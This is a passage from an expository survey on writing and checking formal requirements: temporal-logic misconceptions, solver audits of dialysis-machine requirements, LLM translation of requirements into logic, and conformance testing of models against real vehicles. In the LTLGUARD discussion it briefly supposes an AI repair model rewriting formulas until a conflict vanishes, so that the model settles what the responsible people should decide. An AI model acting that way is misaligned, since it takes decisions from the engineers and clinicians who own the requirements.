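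The tasks were also artificial. Participants worked with coloured lights, toy trains and grid games, mostly without the tools an engineer would have. A solver that produced a trace accepted by "eventually (red and next always (not red))" might have immediately shown them the second red light. But if an engineer builds the same misunderstanding of a requirement into both the formula and the system, the system will satisfy the formula and the tool will find no counterexample.

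### Training tools and a change to Alloy

Some of the same researchers have turned the list of common errors into a free online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). To make a multiple-choice question, the tutor generates a formula, translates it into English and then alters the formula in ways that match known misunderstandings. For example, it might drop "always" from "always (engine on ⇒ eventually headlight on)" and offer the result as a wrong answer. A learner who chooses it sees a trace on which the two formulas differ. After five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the misunderstanding that seems most likely to have caused them.

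By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Mistakes about "always" were again the most common, at 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor is less suited to detecting when people misread "until" as weak until, because its rule for that error turns "A until B" into "(A until B) and eventually B", which means the same thing and so can't serve as a wrong answer. Prasad and colleagues report no controlled test of whether people learn more with the tutor than without it. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game for complete beginners, in which players cast spells whose conditions are temporal-logic formulas. It doesn't report a controlled test of learning either.

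Changing the language can sometimes prevent a mistake without any training. The 57 students in the first study had learned the logic through Electrum, which adds temporal operators to the modelling language Alloy. Electrum used the word "after" for "next", so "after Red" meant that the red light is on at the next moment. In English, "after" joins two clauses. One student, asked for a formula saying that the red light goes off and then on again, wrote "always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)".

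Electrum accepted this because it silently inserted "and" between adjacent terms. The resulting formula required the red light to be both on and off at every moment, which is impossible. Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the board that oversees Alloy, and the board agreed that the language should insert "and" only at line breaks. The student's formula would then produce an error message. The next course also replaced "after" with "next_state", and the answers suggested that this helped.

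Preventing other errors would require new operators. Greenman and colleagues suggest a version of "eventually" that commits to the first matching moment. Many of the people who got "exactly one state" wrong seem to have wanted this. They also note that some people wrote "x and y" or "x ⇒ y" when they meant that y should follow at the next moment. PSL, a language for specifying hardware, already has a form of "⇒" that includes this delay.

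Reviewers may also do better if they don't have to read the formula. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) report that novices did as well as people with relevant training when a tool asked them to accept or reject example traces.

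## Checking that a formal requirement says what was meant

A solver can check a formula for signs of errors before anybody reads it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes four such checks, which are built into VERIMED, a program that audits medical device requirements. Most safety requirements have the form "if p, then q", where p is the trigger and q is the response. The checks also use background facts about the system, such as the range of a gauge.

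### Four questions for a solver

Suppose the background facts are that the tank's level is between 0 and 10 and the pump's flow is between 0 and 1 unit per moment. The table lists the checks in the order an engineer would run them.

| Check | Can all of these hold at once? | Example that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the background facts and every requirement | "The level shall be at least 6" and "The level shall be below 5" | no level satisfies both |
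| Trigger | the background facts and p | "If the level is 12 or more, the flow shall be 0" | the level never exceeds 10 |
| Violation | the background facts, p and not q | "If the level is 8 or more, the flow shall be at most 2" | the flow never exceeds 1 |
| Redundancy | the background facts, all the other requirements, p and not q | "If the level is 9 or more, the flow shall be 0", next to the same rule for 8 or more | any state that breaks it also breaks the other rule |

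For a good requirement, the answer to all four questions is normally "yes", and the solver supplies an example each time. The consistency check comes first because a contradiction implies every statement, so every other requirement in a contradictory set would look redundant.

The consistency check misses conflicts that arise only in certain circumstances, like the one in the flooded mine. The document that Hall and Eiers audited may contain such a conflict. It describes a dialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood through a filter and monitors it for air bubbles. One requirement sets the air limit at 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL per minute, and another sets it at 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400. If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 and 0.3. A solver would report the requirements as consistent because both can be met at other flows, such as 150. To find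 the conflict, an engineer has to check whether both can hold at a flow of 200.

The trigger check catches some plain errors, such as the switch height mistyped as 12. The violation check is useful when a translator has mistaken an obligation for a fact, as could happen with the lift doors. If the rule about the doors is already among the background facts, the solver will find no state that violates it, which shows that the rule was assumed.

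Redundancy takes the most judgement to assess. VERIMED flagged 2 of the 64 dialysis requirements as redundant. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the patient's return line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement in the document requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. If the limit is 50 mmHg, a machine that obeys this rule never drops below 72.5, so the alarm never has to sound. But the alarm is there for cases where the pressure falls when it shouldn't, so deleting it as redundant would remove a safeguard. Hall and Eiers treat the flag only as a reason to look at the requirement.

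None of the four checks detects a requirement that is clear, consistent and wrong. Suppose the engineer types 9.5 instead of 8, and the requirement becomes "If the level is 9.5 or more, the flow shall be 0". It passes all four checks because it is compatible with the other requirements, the level can reach 9.5, running the pump when the level is 9.6 would violate it, and no other requirement implies it. But under this requirement the pump can still run when the level is 9.4. The level can then rise to 10.4 in one moment, and the tank overflows at 10.

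Hall and Eiers confirmed this limit in an experiment. They wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and put these into the set one at a time. One original requires the machine to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C, and its faulty version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets were still consistent.

VERIMED's formulas describe single states, so they can only approximate a requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) runs the consistency check on temporal logic instead. When formulas conflict, the tool shows the engineer a small group that can't all hold and passes the same group to an AI model for automatic repair. The repair helps if the model mistranslated a requirement. But if the requirements themselves conflict, the model might rewrite a formula until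 the conflict disappears, even though the people responsible should have settled it.

### Choosing examples that separate two readings

To catch a clear but wrong requirement, someone who knows what was meant has to check what the requirement permits. Single traces seem easier to judge than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues reanalysed earlier survey data and found that the respondents matched traces to formulas more accurately than participants in their own experiment judged specifications. However, the survey respondents already knew some of the logic.

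Random traces are a poor way to choose between two readings of a requirement, because the readings usually agree on most of them. If each reading is written as a formula, a solver can search for a *distinguishing trace*, which satisfies exactly one of the two formulas. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. For "The pump must be off when the level is high", one such trace is the earlier example, where the pump stops and then restarts while the level is still high. The customer only has to decide whether that behavior is acceptable.

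Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a program that finds a formula this way without showing the user any logic. In their example, a robot picks up and delivers objects, and the intended rule is that a delivery follows every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The user first accepts a trace with a pickup and then a delivery, and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. The program then prompts the user for any missing requirements, and the user answers in English that the object should be delivered after a pickup.

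The program then compares formulas that fit these answers. At one point its best guess and a rival are:

- *Best guess:* always (pickup ⇒ eventually next deliver)
- *Rival:* always (pickup ⇒ next ((not pickup) until deliver))

The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the guess and violates the rival. The user rejects the trace, so the program discards its guess and every other formula that accepts the trace. After the user has labelled 16 traces, every remaining formula is equivalent to the rival, which is the intended rule. Without the English hint, the user has to label 20.

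Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates to choose from. It found every target when it compared all the rivals, and needed on average fewer than seven questions beyond ten starting traces. However, another program played the user and labelled every trace correctly. A wrong label would permanently eliminate the right formula, and somebody who mislabels 3% of traces has only about a 61% chance of getting 16 in a row right (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The traces also contain only events that somebody has listed in advance, so they can't show whether an operator pressed a reset button if nobody thought of one.

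*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar method for programming tasks. The tool, TiCoder, looks for inputs where an AI model's candidate programs give different outputs, then asks the user whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. A user who answers "no" wants each shared element only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. These were small benchmark tasks where a developer can usually tell what the right output is, but a question about an alarm limit may need a clinician.

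### Autoformalisation and the likeliest reading

*Autoformalisation* is the use of an AI model to translate natural language into a formal language. Its typical fault is that the model chooses the most likely reading of an ambiguous sentence without mentioning the others. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For [1,2,3,2,4], the user might want [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which drops every number that appeared more than once. A typical model writes a program for the first reading, whichever the user meant.

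People also disambiguate silently, as the student teams did with the electronic pet. But a model can do it to a whole document in minutes, and nobody has to hold a meeting in which the question might come up. Andresel and colleagues give a requirement that looks too simple to go wrong, "every request is followed by a grant". It has at least three readings:

- *In the same step:* always (request ⇒ grant)
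- *In the next step:* always (request ⇒ next grant)
- *At some later step:* always (request ⇒ next eventually grant)

Three studies from 2026 measured how often language models translate requirements correctly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real documents five times, then marked the 450 formulas by hand. Andresel and colleagues tested small open models that a company can run on its own computers. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested translation into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about, such as "the drone can guarantee that it will return to base".

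| Source | Model | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | 15 requirements, 5 attempts each | 83% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | same | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | same | 75% |
| | GPT 5-mini, the lowest of the six | same | 63% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, without their tool's help | 70 requirements | 69% |
| | Mistral-Nemo-12B, without their tool's help | same | 31% |
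| Aruta and colleagues | best small open model, after special training | held-out part of a set of 1,100 | 84% |
| | best proprietary model, given a few examples | same | 86% |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current rates are probably higher. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the averages. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. The models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula was:

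always ((selected and not emcon and not hero) ⇒ next override_permitted)

This guarantees the override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid the override when one of them does. The formula would probably pass all four solver checks, but a user who saw an example with EMCON active and the override permitted would reject it immediately.

Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that matched a requirement's meaning, and recognised that an unstructured sentence can have several correct formalisations. A model could therefore score 100% without flagging any ambiguity, by choosing a plausible reading every time, even if the customer wanted a different one.

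Aruta and colleagues handled one kind of ambiguity differently, by listing a formula for each reading in their answer key. For example, "Every agent can prevent a breach" could mean that each agent can prevent some breach or that there is one breach they can all prevent. But an AI model graded the answers, and the score depends on which model is used. The open model Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with human experts, while the strongest proprietary models rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

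A language model can also list the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence when asked. In a small test reported in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), ChatGPT wrote the readings of five such sentences as formulas, and 11 of the 14 formulas matched a valid reading. In most of the failures, it attached a condition to the wrong time interval.

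### VERIMED and the dialysis machine

VERIMED has a language model translate the same requirement into a formula several times and checks whether the results differ. Hall and Eiers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a setting that encourages varied output, to translate each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times. The solver then compared the formulas in pairs and found that they were not all equivalent for 12 of the requirements.

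One of the 12 requires the temperature of the dialysis fluid to be "within 33 to 40°C". Hall and Eiers illustrate the differences with three formulas for a temperature t:

- 33 < t < 40
- 33 ≤ t ≤ 40
- 33 < t ≤ 40

The solver reports 33 and 40 as the temperatures where the formulas disagree. VERIMED gives these examples to the model, which rewrites the English sentence, and the process repeats until all five translations agree. This eventually happened for all 64 requirements.

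The published counts include 14 different formulas for one requirement and 6 for each of two others, which is impossible with only five translations per requirement. This error doesn't necessarily affect the figure of 12, but it makes the degree of disagreement hard to interpret. Some of the disagreement may also come from the model's mistakes rather than from ambiguity in the text.

Agreement after a rewrite shows that the new text is stable, but not that it is right. The rewritten temperature requirement includes both 33 and 40, but no clinician chose those boundaries. The model also settled on an air limit of 0.2 mL for a flow of exactly 200 mL per minute. That is the stricter limit, so it may well be safer, but choosing it is still a decision about a medical device.

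Some of the rewrites changed more than a boundary:

| Original | After the rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The pump doses anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". | It doses at exactly the set rate. | The option of a set volume is gone. |
| After a certain step, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore". | It cannot be started or kept running. | A pump that is already running now has to stop. |
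| The temperature "parameter" must be within 33 to 40 °C. | The temperature "setting" must be within 33 to 40 °C inclusive. | A machine with the right setting and a faulty heater complies. |

VERIMED shows the final text to a user for review, but a reviewer who sees only the rewritten sentence may not notice that an option has disappeared. It would be safer to show the original next to the rewrite, with the example on which the translations disagreed, and to ask the user for a decision before the model rewrites anything.

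Hall and Eiers also planted 256 faults, including suppressed alarms, wrong values and missing conditions for changing mode, based on kinds of failure in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. The solver detected 249 of them (97%) by comparing each faulty requirement with the formula for the original. A new document has no correct version to compare against, so the result doesn't show that VERIMED would find 97% of its faults. The method may be useful for showing what changes when somebody edits an approved requirement.

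### Why agreement between translations can mislead

All 64 requirements also passed a *round-trip* test, in which the model translates a requirement into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The round trip can't detect when the model picks one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging it. Suppose the model turns "within 33 to 40" into 33 ≤ t ≤ 40. It then translates the formula as "at least 33 and at most 40", which becomes 33 ≤ t ≤ 40 again. The solver compares only the two formulas, so they can match even if the customer meant something else by "within". The 12 ambiguous requirements passed the test along with the rest, apparently in their original wording.

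The method comes from Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, who acknowledge that it can miss errors. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version lacks it too, and the second formula will probably repeat the omission. They tested the round trip on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed before any repair. They then used a separate language model to compare the English versions with the original rules. It flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. That model also makes mistakes, so the percentages are rough, but passing seems to be real, though not very strong, evidence of a faithful translation.

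Comparing the new English with the original sentence would help. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes comparing the two texts clause by clause in both directions. Such a check could have caught the missing "or set volume".

Taking a vote among several translations has a similar weakness, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to formalise a small task 30 times. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. The most common formula got 8 votes, and the correct one got 5. The most common formula was wrong because it always allowed −1 as an answer.

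Dai and colleagues try to break this pattern by making the model formalise the task separately in two small formal languages. Their program builds both languages from fragments of the model's first attempts, designing them so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The program accepts a result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

The method was tested on two sets of programming tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, both fairly small models. A formula counted as correct if it fitted the known right answers and rejected every faulty program in the test. The table shows the share of accepted formulas that were correct, averaged over three model settings.

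| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every formula | 36% | 21% |
| Round trip | 55% | 29% |
| Majority choice among translations | 58% | 44% |
| Two languages | 67% | 58% |

The two-language method did best, but at least a third of the formulas it accepted were wrong. It accepted a formula for only 30% of the tasks in the easier set and 9% in the harder one, and left the rest unresolved. Leaving requirements unresolved is an advantage in safety work, because they then go to a person.

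One task shows how a choice of interpretation can stay hidden. The task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, and its description doesn't cover the case where the second word is empty. Of 22 valid direct translations, 13 required the answer "true" in that case, and only 2 were in the main group that required "false". In one of the artificial languages, 8 of 10 translations required "false", while in the other all 10 required "true". The model was more consistent within each artificial language than in direct translation, but the usual answer differed between the two. Dai and colleagues conclude that only the user can decide which answer is right.

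This also limits what we can infer about the 52 dialysis requirements that VERIMED didn't flag. If a reading appears in 2 of 22 translations, five translations will all miss it about 62% of the time (since (20/22)⁵ ≈ 0.62). So the count of 12 ambiguous requirements may be too low.

### Who can settle what a requirement means

Nguyen, Sayar and colleagues argue in *Identifying and Fixing Ambiguities in, and Semantically Accurate Formalisation of, Behavioural Requirements* (2025) that nobody can fully automate this step. They say tools can help find ambiguities, but fixing them takes a deep understanding of the system and its surroundings, and sometimes hard negotiation between the people affected.

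Their example is a set of requirements for a nursing department's information system, which they formalised by hand. They sorted the ambiguities into five types:

- *System:* does the software serve the whole university or only the nursing department?
- *Lexical:* is a "class" a group of students, a meeting or a course?
- *Syntactic:* in "clinical classes or sections", do the sections have to be clinical?
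- *Semantic:* does "Program Administrators shall be able to" mean each of them, some of them or all of them acting together?
- *Silence:* how quickly must the system respond?

Nguyen and colleagues couldn't consult the people who had written the requirements, so they chose the readings that seemed most plausible. They admit that some choices were arbitrary. Without access to the customer, these experienced engineers had to guess the intended meaning, much as an AI model would.

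They wrote that the necessary understanding was beyond the tools of the time and would probably remain so for a long while. The part about domain knowledge looks too pessimistic now. When VERIMED rewrote a requirement about "permissible limits" for the fluid's conductivity, it filled in 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm, the figures given in another requirement in the document. A current model can probably also supply a good deal of information about dialysis. The point about negotiation is more convincing. If a stricter air limit means more false alarms, somebody has to decide how many are acceptable, and even a model trained on all the medical literature would lack the authority to decide that for the manufacturer and the hospital.

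Lahiri reaches a similar conclusion in discussing AI-written software. A program can be tested against its specification, but only the user can finally judge whether the specification matches what they want. Research should therefore aim to learn as much as possible from each question put to the user.

Users can, for example, supply a few right answers, and a program can check that the specification accepts them and rejects altered versions of them. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. The automatic test showed that an empty result always satisfied it, even when the lists had elements in common.

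The argument works best when one user already has a definite intention. A dialysis machine has many users, including patients, nurses, the manufacturer and regulators, and they may disagree. They may also never have considered a temperature of exactly 40 °C. In that case somebody has to make a new decision and give reasons for it, because there is no existing intention for the question to uncover.

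A user can also correctly confirm that a formula says what they meant, but be wrong about what the system needs. Nguyen and colleagues call this defect inadequacy. Their example is a 1978 aircraft accident at Cranbrook that killed 42 people. A requirement for the thrust reversers, which help to slow an aircraft after landing, suited most situations but was completely inappropriate in the one that occurred. The people who wrote the requirement might well have approved a formula that expressed it faithfully.

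For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues use formal requirements mainly to run simulations. A program generates random situations that fit the stated assumptions, and reports whether each situation tested a requirement and whether the system met it. The people responsible can then object to behaviour they would never have thought to ask about. But if the assumptions wrongly exclude a dangerous situation, the simulations will not show it.

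## Testing a formal model against measurements of the real system

Even when everybody agrees on a formal requirement, a proof of it guarantees nothing about a machine that behaves differently from the model. The proof for the pump and tank assumes that the pump adds at most 1 unit of fuel per moment, and somebody has to measure the pump to find out whether that is true. Engineers do this in a loop:

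1. Choose the quantities that the requirement depends on, such as the fuel level or a car's position.
2. Record these quantities on the real system while varying its inputs.
3. Run the model with the same inputs from the same starting point.
4. Measure how far the model and the recordings disagree.
5. If they disagree too much, correct the model or widen the range of behaviour it allows, then repeat the proof, because the old proof was about the old model.

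Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) point out in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* that comparing a model with a given set of recordings is fairly easy. It is much harder to decide which recordings to make and when there are enough of them.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give three reasons to compare the model with the real system, even though testing the requirement directly on the system may seem simpler. A component from another company may not let testers observe enough to check the formal requirement. Some requirements exist only in plain English or in a collection of tests. And nobody writes down everything that matters about a complex system, so it can meet every written requirement and still do something undesirable.

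Comparing the model with measurements can also reveal a danger before the requirement fails. Suppose the real pump adds 1.4 units per moment. In a test that starts at 7.1 units, the fuel rises to 8.5, the switch registers, and the pump stops one moment later at 9.9. The requirement holds because the tank has not overflowed, but the measurements contradict the model, which permits a rise of at most 1 unit per moment. If the test had started at 7.5, the same pump would have taken the fuel to 10.3 and overflowed the tank.

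### Closeness in time and value

A model's trace and a real one almost never match exactly, because clocks drift, parts vary and models leave things out. Abbas and colleagues therefore allow a difference of less than τ (tau) seconds in time and less than ε (epsilon) units in value. Two traces are *(τ, ε)-close* if both of these conditions hold:

- For every point of the first trace, at time t with value y, the second trace has a point at some time s with value z such that |t − s| < τ and |y − z| < ε.
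- The same is true with the two traces swapped.

For systems that switch between modes, matching points must also come after the same number of switches.

Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle and stops short of it, and the real car reacts about a second later than the model:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the model (metres) | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
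| Distance of the real car (metres) | 10.0 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The real and modeled distances differ by as much as 3.8 m at the same second. But the traces are close if we allow a time difference of τ = 1.5 seconds and a distance difference of ε = 0.5 m. For example, the real car's 6.3 m at second 2 matches the model's 6.0 m at second 1.

Suppose an engineer has proved that the car in the model never comes within 2.0 m of the obstacle, and that every real trace is close to the model's trace for the same inputs, with ε = 0.5 m. At any moment of a real trace, the distance differs by less than 0.5 m from the model's distance at some nearby moment. The model's distance is always at least 2.0 m, so the real car always stays more than 1.5 m away. The difference in time doesn't matter here, because the requirement is the same at every moment. If the real car has to stay 2.0 m away, the engineer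 must prove that the car in the model stays 2.5 m away.

This argument relies on finding a matching model point for every real point. If the real car lurched to 1.2 m for an instant, the lurch would have no match in the model's trace, even though every point of that trace would still match a real one. Requirements that something eventually happens rely instead on finding a real point for every model point. For example, if the car in the model reaches its destination, the real car has to get close to that destination too.

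A requirement with a deadline also needs a time margin. In the table, the model comes within 2.5 m of the obstacle by 3 seconds, when the real car is still 3.7 m away. Closeness adds ε to the distance and τ to the deadline, so it guarantees only that the real car comes within 3.0 m by 4.5 seconds.

If a requirement applies during a fixed period, that period shrinks at both ends when a result is carried over from the model to the real system. Rausch and Oehlerking give the example of a model whose speed stays above 10 from second 1 to second 3. This shows only that the real system's speed is above 10 − ε from second 1 + τ to second 3 − τ. A moment just after second 1 in the real system may match a moment just before second 1 in the model, when the requirement did not yet apply.

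Two traces can be close even if events less than the timing tolerance τ apart happen in a different order. For example, suppose the model speeds up at 1.0 seconds and slows down at 1.1, while the real car slows down at 1.0 and speeds up at 1.1. The traces can still be close with τ = 0.2 seconds. A proof that the model speeds up before it slows down would then not hold for the real car.

*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) describes a measure that avoids this problem. The Skorokhod distance allows the time axis to be stretched and squeezed, as long as the order of events stays the same. Traces a small distance apart satisfy slightly relaxed versions of the same timed formulas. However, a single number limits the differences in both time and value, so the result depends on whether the engineer measures in metres or centimetres.

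To find τ and ε, Abbas and colleagues use an optimisation program that looks for inputs on which the model and the implementation differ most. Traces that are close for one pair of values are also close for any larger pair, so the program can find the smallest values by repeatedly halving the search range. There may be no single best pair, because accepting a longer delay often permits a smaller ε. The probability of finding an existing mismatch approaches 1 only as the search continues indefinitely, so a finite search that finds none is evidence that ε holds, but doesn't guarantee it for untried inputs.

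In *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017) use an engine's fuel-supply controller as their main example. Both of the systems they compare are computer models. They call this model-to-model conformance, as opposed to model-to-system conformance, which requires measurements. Comparing a simple model with a detailed simulator is useful because the simulator is easy to run, but somebody still has to compare the simulator with the engine.

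### Models that allow a range of behaviour

Khakpour and Mousavi note in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the models behind (τ, ε)-closeness are deterministic, so the same inputs and starting point always give the same trace. Wind, bumps and imperfect sensors prevent a real car from repeating a trace exactly.

The alternative is to build the variation into the model. The model then allows any disturbance within stated bounds, such as a sideways drift of up to 0.07 m per second. A program computes the *reachable set* for each moment, which contains every state the car could be in by then. If no reachable set overlaps with an obstacle, the car in the model is safe. Recordings can agree with such a model in two ways:

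- *Trace conformance:* for each recorded run, some choice of disturbances and measurement errors within the bounds makes the model reproduce the whole run.
- *Reachset conformance:* at each moment, the recorded point lies inside the reachable set, after widening the set by the allowed measurement error.

Reachset conformance is weaker. Suppose the model allows a car to be off-centre by any fixed amount up to 0.2 m, and a real car weaves within that range. Every recorded point lies inside the reachable set, but no single run of the model weaves. A proof that the model never leaves its lane therefore also holds for the real car, but a proof that it never weaves does not. Hartung and colleagues accept this limitation because avoiding a collision is the same kind of requirement as staying in the lane, and because reachset conformance often needs less disturbance in the model.

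The bounds must be wide enough to cover the real system's behaviour but narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Suppose a car takes 5 seconds to pass a parked lorry and must stay at least 2.0 m away from it. Without any disturbance, the modelled car passes at 2.4 m. In the recorded runs, the car drifts steadily sideways by up to 0.3 m in total.

| Drift allowed in the model | Reachable set after 5 seconds | Covers the recordings? | Smallest distance in the model | Proof |
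|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m/s | ±0.20 m | no | 2.20 m | succeeds, but for a car that drifts less than the real one |
| 0.07 m/s | ±0.35 m | yes | 2.05 m | succeeds |
| 0.10 m/s | ±0.50 m | yes | 1.90 m | fails |

A failed proof in the last row doesn't mean the real car is dangerous. The engineer may need a more accurate model, a better controller or a wider path around the lorry.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Hartung and colleagues look for the smallest disturbance bounds that still explain all the recordings. The answer is usually not unique, because a car that ends up in the wrong place could have had a disturbance in its speed or in its acceleration. Finding the best equations and bounds together also takes too much computation, so they first fix the equations, using physics or a separate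 set of recordings, and then look for the bounds.

### Test drives with a Volkswagen Passat

The research project UnCoVerCPS tried this approach on a test car belonging to DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The car was a 2009 Volkswagen Passat that could follow a preset path by itself. Satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded its movement 100 times a second, or once every 10 cm at the test speed of 10 m per second.

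Hartung and colleagues used recordings from December 2016 of a car performing four manoeuvres: a lane change, a double lane change, a swerve (a double lane change with no pause between the two changes) and a slalom. The car performed each manoeuvre five times gently, with a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and five times more sharply, with up to 4 m/s², which gave 40 recordings.

The researchers compared these with a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. One version of the model used the steering angle and acceleration measured on the car as inputs. The other used the values that the controller had requested, and included the delay before the car carried out a request. In one test run, the requested and measured steering angles differed by more than 2 degrees. Modelling the delay reduced the mismatch to about half a degree. A proof about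 the whole car needs the second version, because the controller can only make requests.

For each version, the researchers found a single set of bounds with which the model could reproduce all 40 runs from start to finish. Some manoeuvres, especially the sharper ones, needed wider bounds than others. But when the researchers computed reachable sets with the bounds that covered all 40 runs, the sets did not converge, so they gave no prediction that a proof could use. Hartung and colleagues suspect that the car's sensors and actuators were part of the cause. If all the sensor and actuator errors were at their worst at the same time, even the real car might become unstable.

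The team then tried reachset conformance, using a polynomial approximation of the model to speed up the computation. The approximation does no harm if engineers use the same approximate model in the tests and in the proof. This time the team found usable bounds for the gentle lane change and gentle double lane change, though the reachable sets were still wide. They found no usable bounds for the other six versions.

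Rausch and Oehlerking reported a better method in 2018. Their program starts with no disturbance and looks for a recorded point outside the reachable set. It then widens the disturbance bounds toward that point and recomputes the sets, repeating until every point is inside. It compares only the car's position and heading, because those are what matter in a collision.

One model produced this way covered all 20 runs of the four gentle manoeuvres, about 3 km of driving. Its reachable sets were at most 0.40 m long and 0.31 m wide. Rausch and Oehlerking consider this narrow enough for a proof, whereas with a width of over half a metre the car might already be in the next lane.

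However, the program cannot finish until it has covered every recording, so covering 20 out of 20 does not test the model. For a real test, the researchers built each model from three of the manoeuvres and tried it on the fourth. The table shows the results, together with the widths for the model built from all four.

| Manoeuvre left out | Covered by the model built from the other three? | Sideways spread of the recordings | Sideways width of the set predicted by the model built from all four |
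|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | yes | 0.11 m | 0.31 m |
| Double lane change | yes | 0.09 m | 0.30 m |
| Swerve | no | 0.12 m | 0.31 m |
| Slalom | no | 0.11 m | 0.29 m |

The model failed on the two most demanding manoeuvres, so bounds set from recordings of easier driving did not cover harder driving. The final model covers the swerve and the slalom because the researchers included them when they set its bounds, which left no manoeuvre to test it on. The work also did not include the sharper versions of the manoeuvres. Rausch and Oehlerking say the model needs more data, including data not used to build it.

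Allowing for measurement error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Rausch and Oehlerking allowed 5 cm for position, so a recorded point can be 5 cm outside the reachable set and still count as inside. The car's true position may be another 5 cm out. A proof with a margin of only a few centimetres would therefore need a larger one.

### How much a number of successful runs can show

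A set-based model has to cover every recording, so a single freak gust of wind can widen its bounds permanently. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow for rare exceptions instead. Let d be the largest gap between the model's trace and the real one at any moment of a run. The model and the real system are *(ε, δ)-conformant* if

Prob(d ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

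When a property proved for the model is carried over to the real system, the failure probabilities add up in the worst case. Suppose the model stays at least 2.0 m from the obstacle in at least 99% of runs, and the gap between the model and the real car is at most 0.5 m in at least 98% of runs. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never occur in the same run, so together they affect 3% of runs. The real car therefore stays at least 1.5 m from the obstacle in at least 97% of runs.

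*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses a less strict definition, in which two systems conform if they satisfy chosen formulas with nearly the same probability. Qin and colleagues object that such systems can behave in completely different ways. For example, a model and a real car might both get too close to an obstacle in 1% of runs, the model because it brakes late and the car because it skids. The looser definition may be enough if only that percentage matters, but the percentages for the model and the car could differ on a wet road.

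To estimate how often mismatches occur, engineers need independent runs. If a mismatch has probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If mismatches happened in 1% of runs or more, 300 runs without a mismatch would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so an engineer who observes 300 clean runs can put an upper limit of roughly 1% on the mismatch rate, with 95% confidence.

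Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. Twenty clean runs would give a limit of 14%, but the 20 runs with the DLR car don't support even that, because the researchers used them to set the model's bounds. Scenario theory can account for such fitting if the runs are independent. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling* uses it to calculate the probability that a new run will stay inside the reachable sets. This probability rises with the number of runs used to find the bounds.

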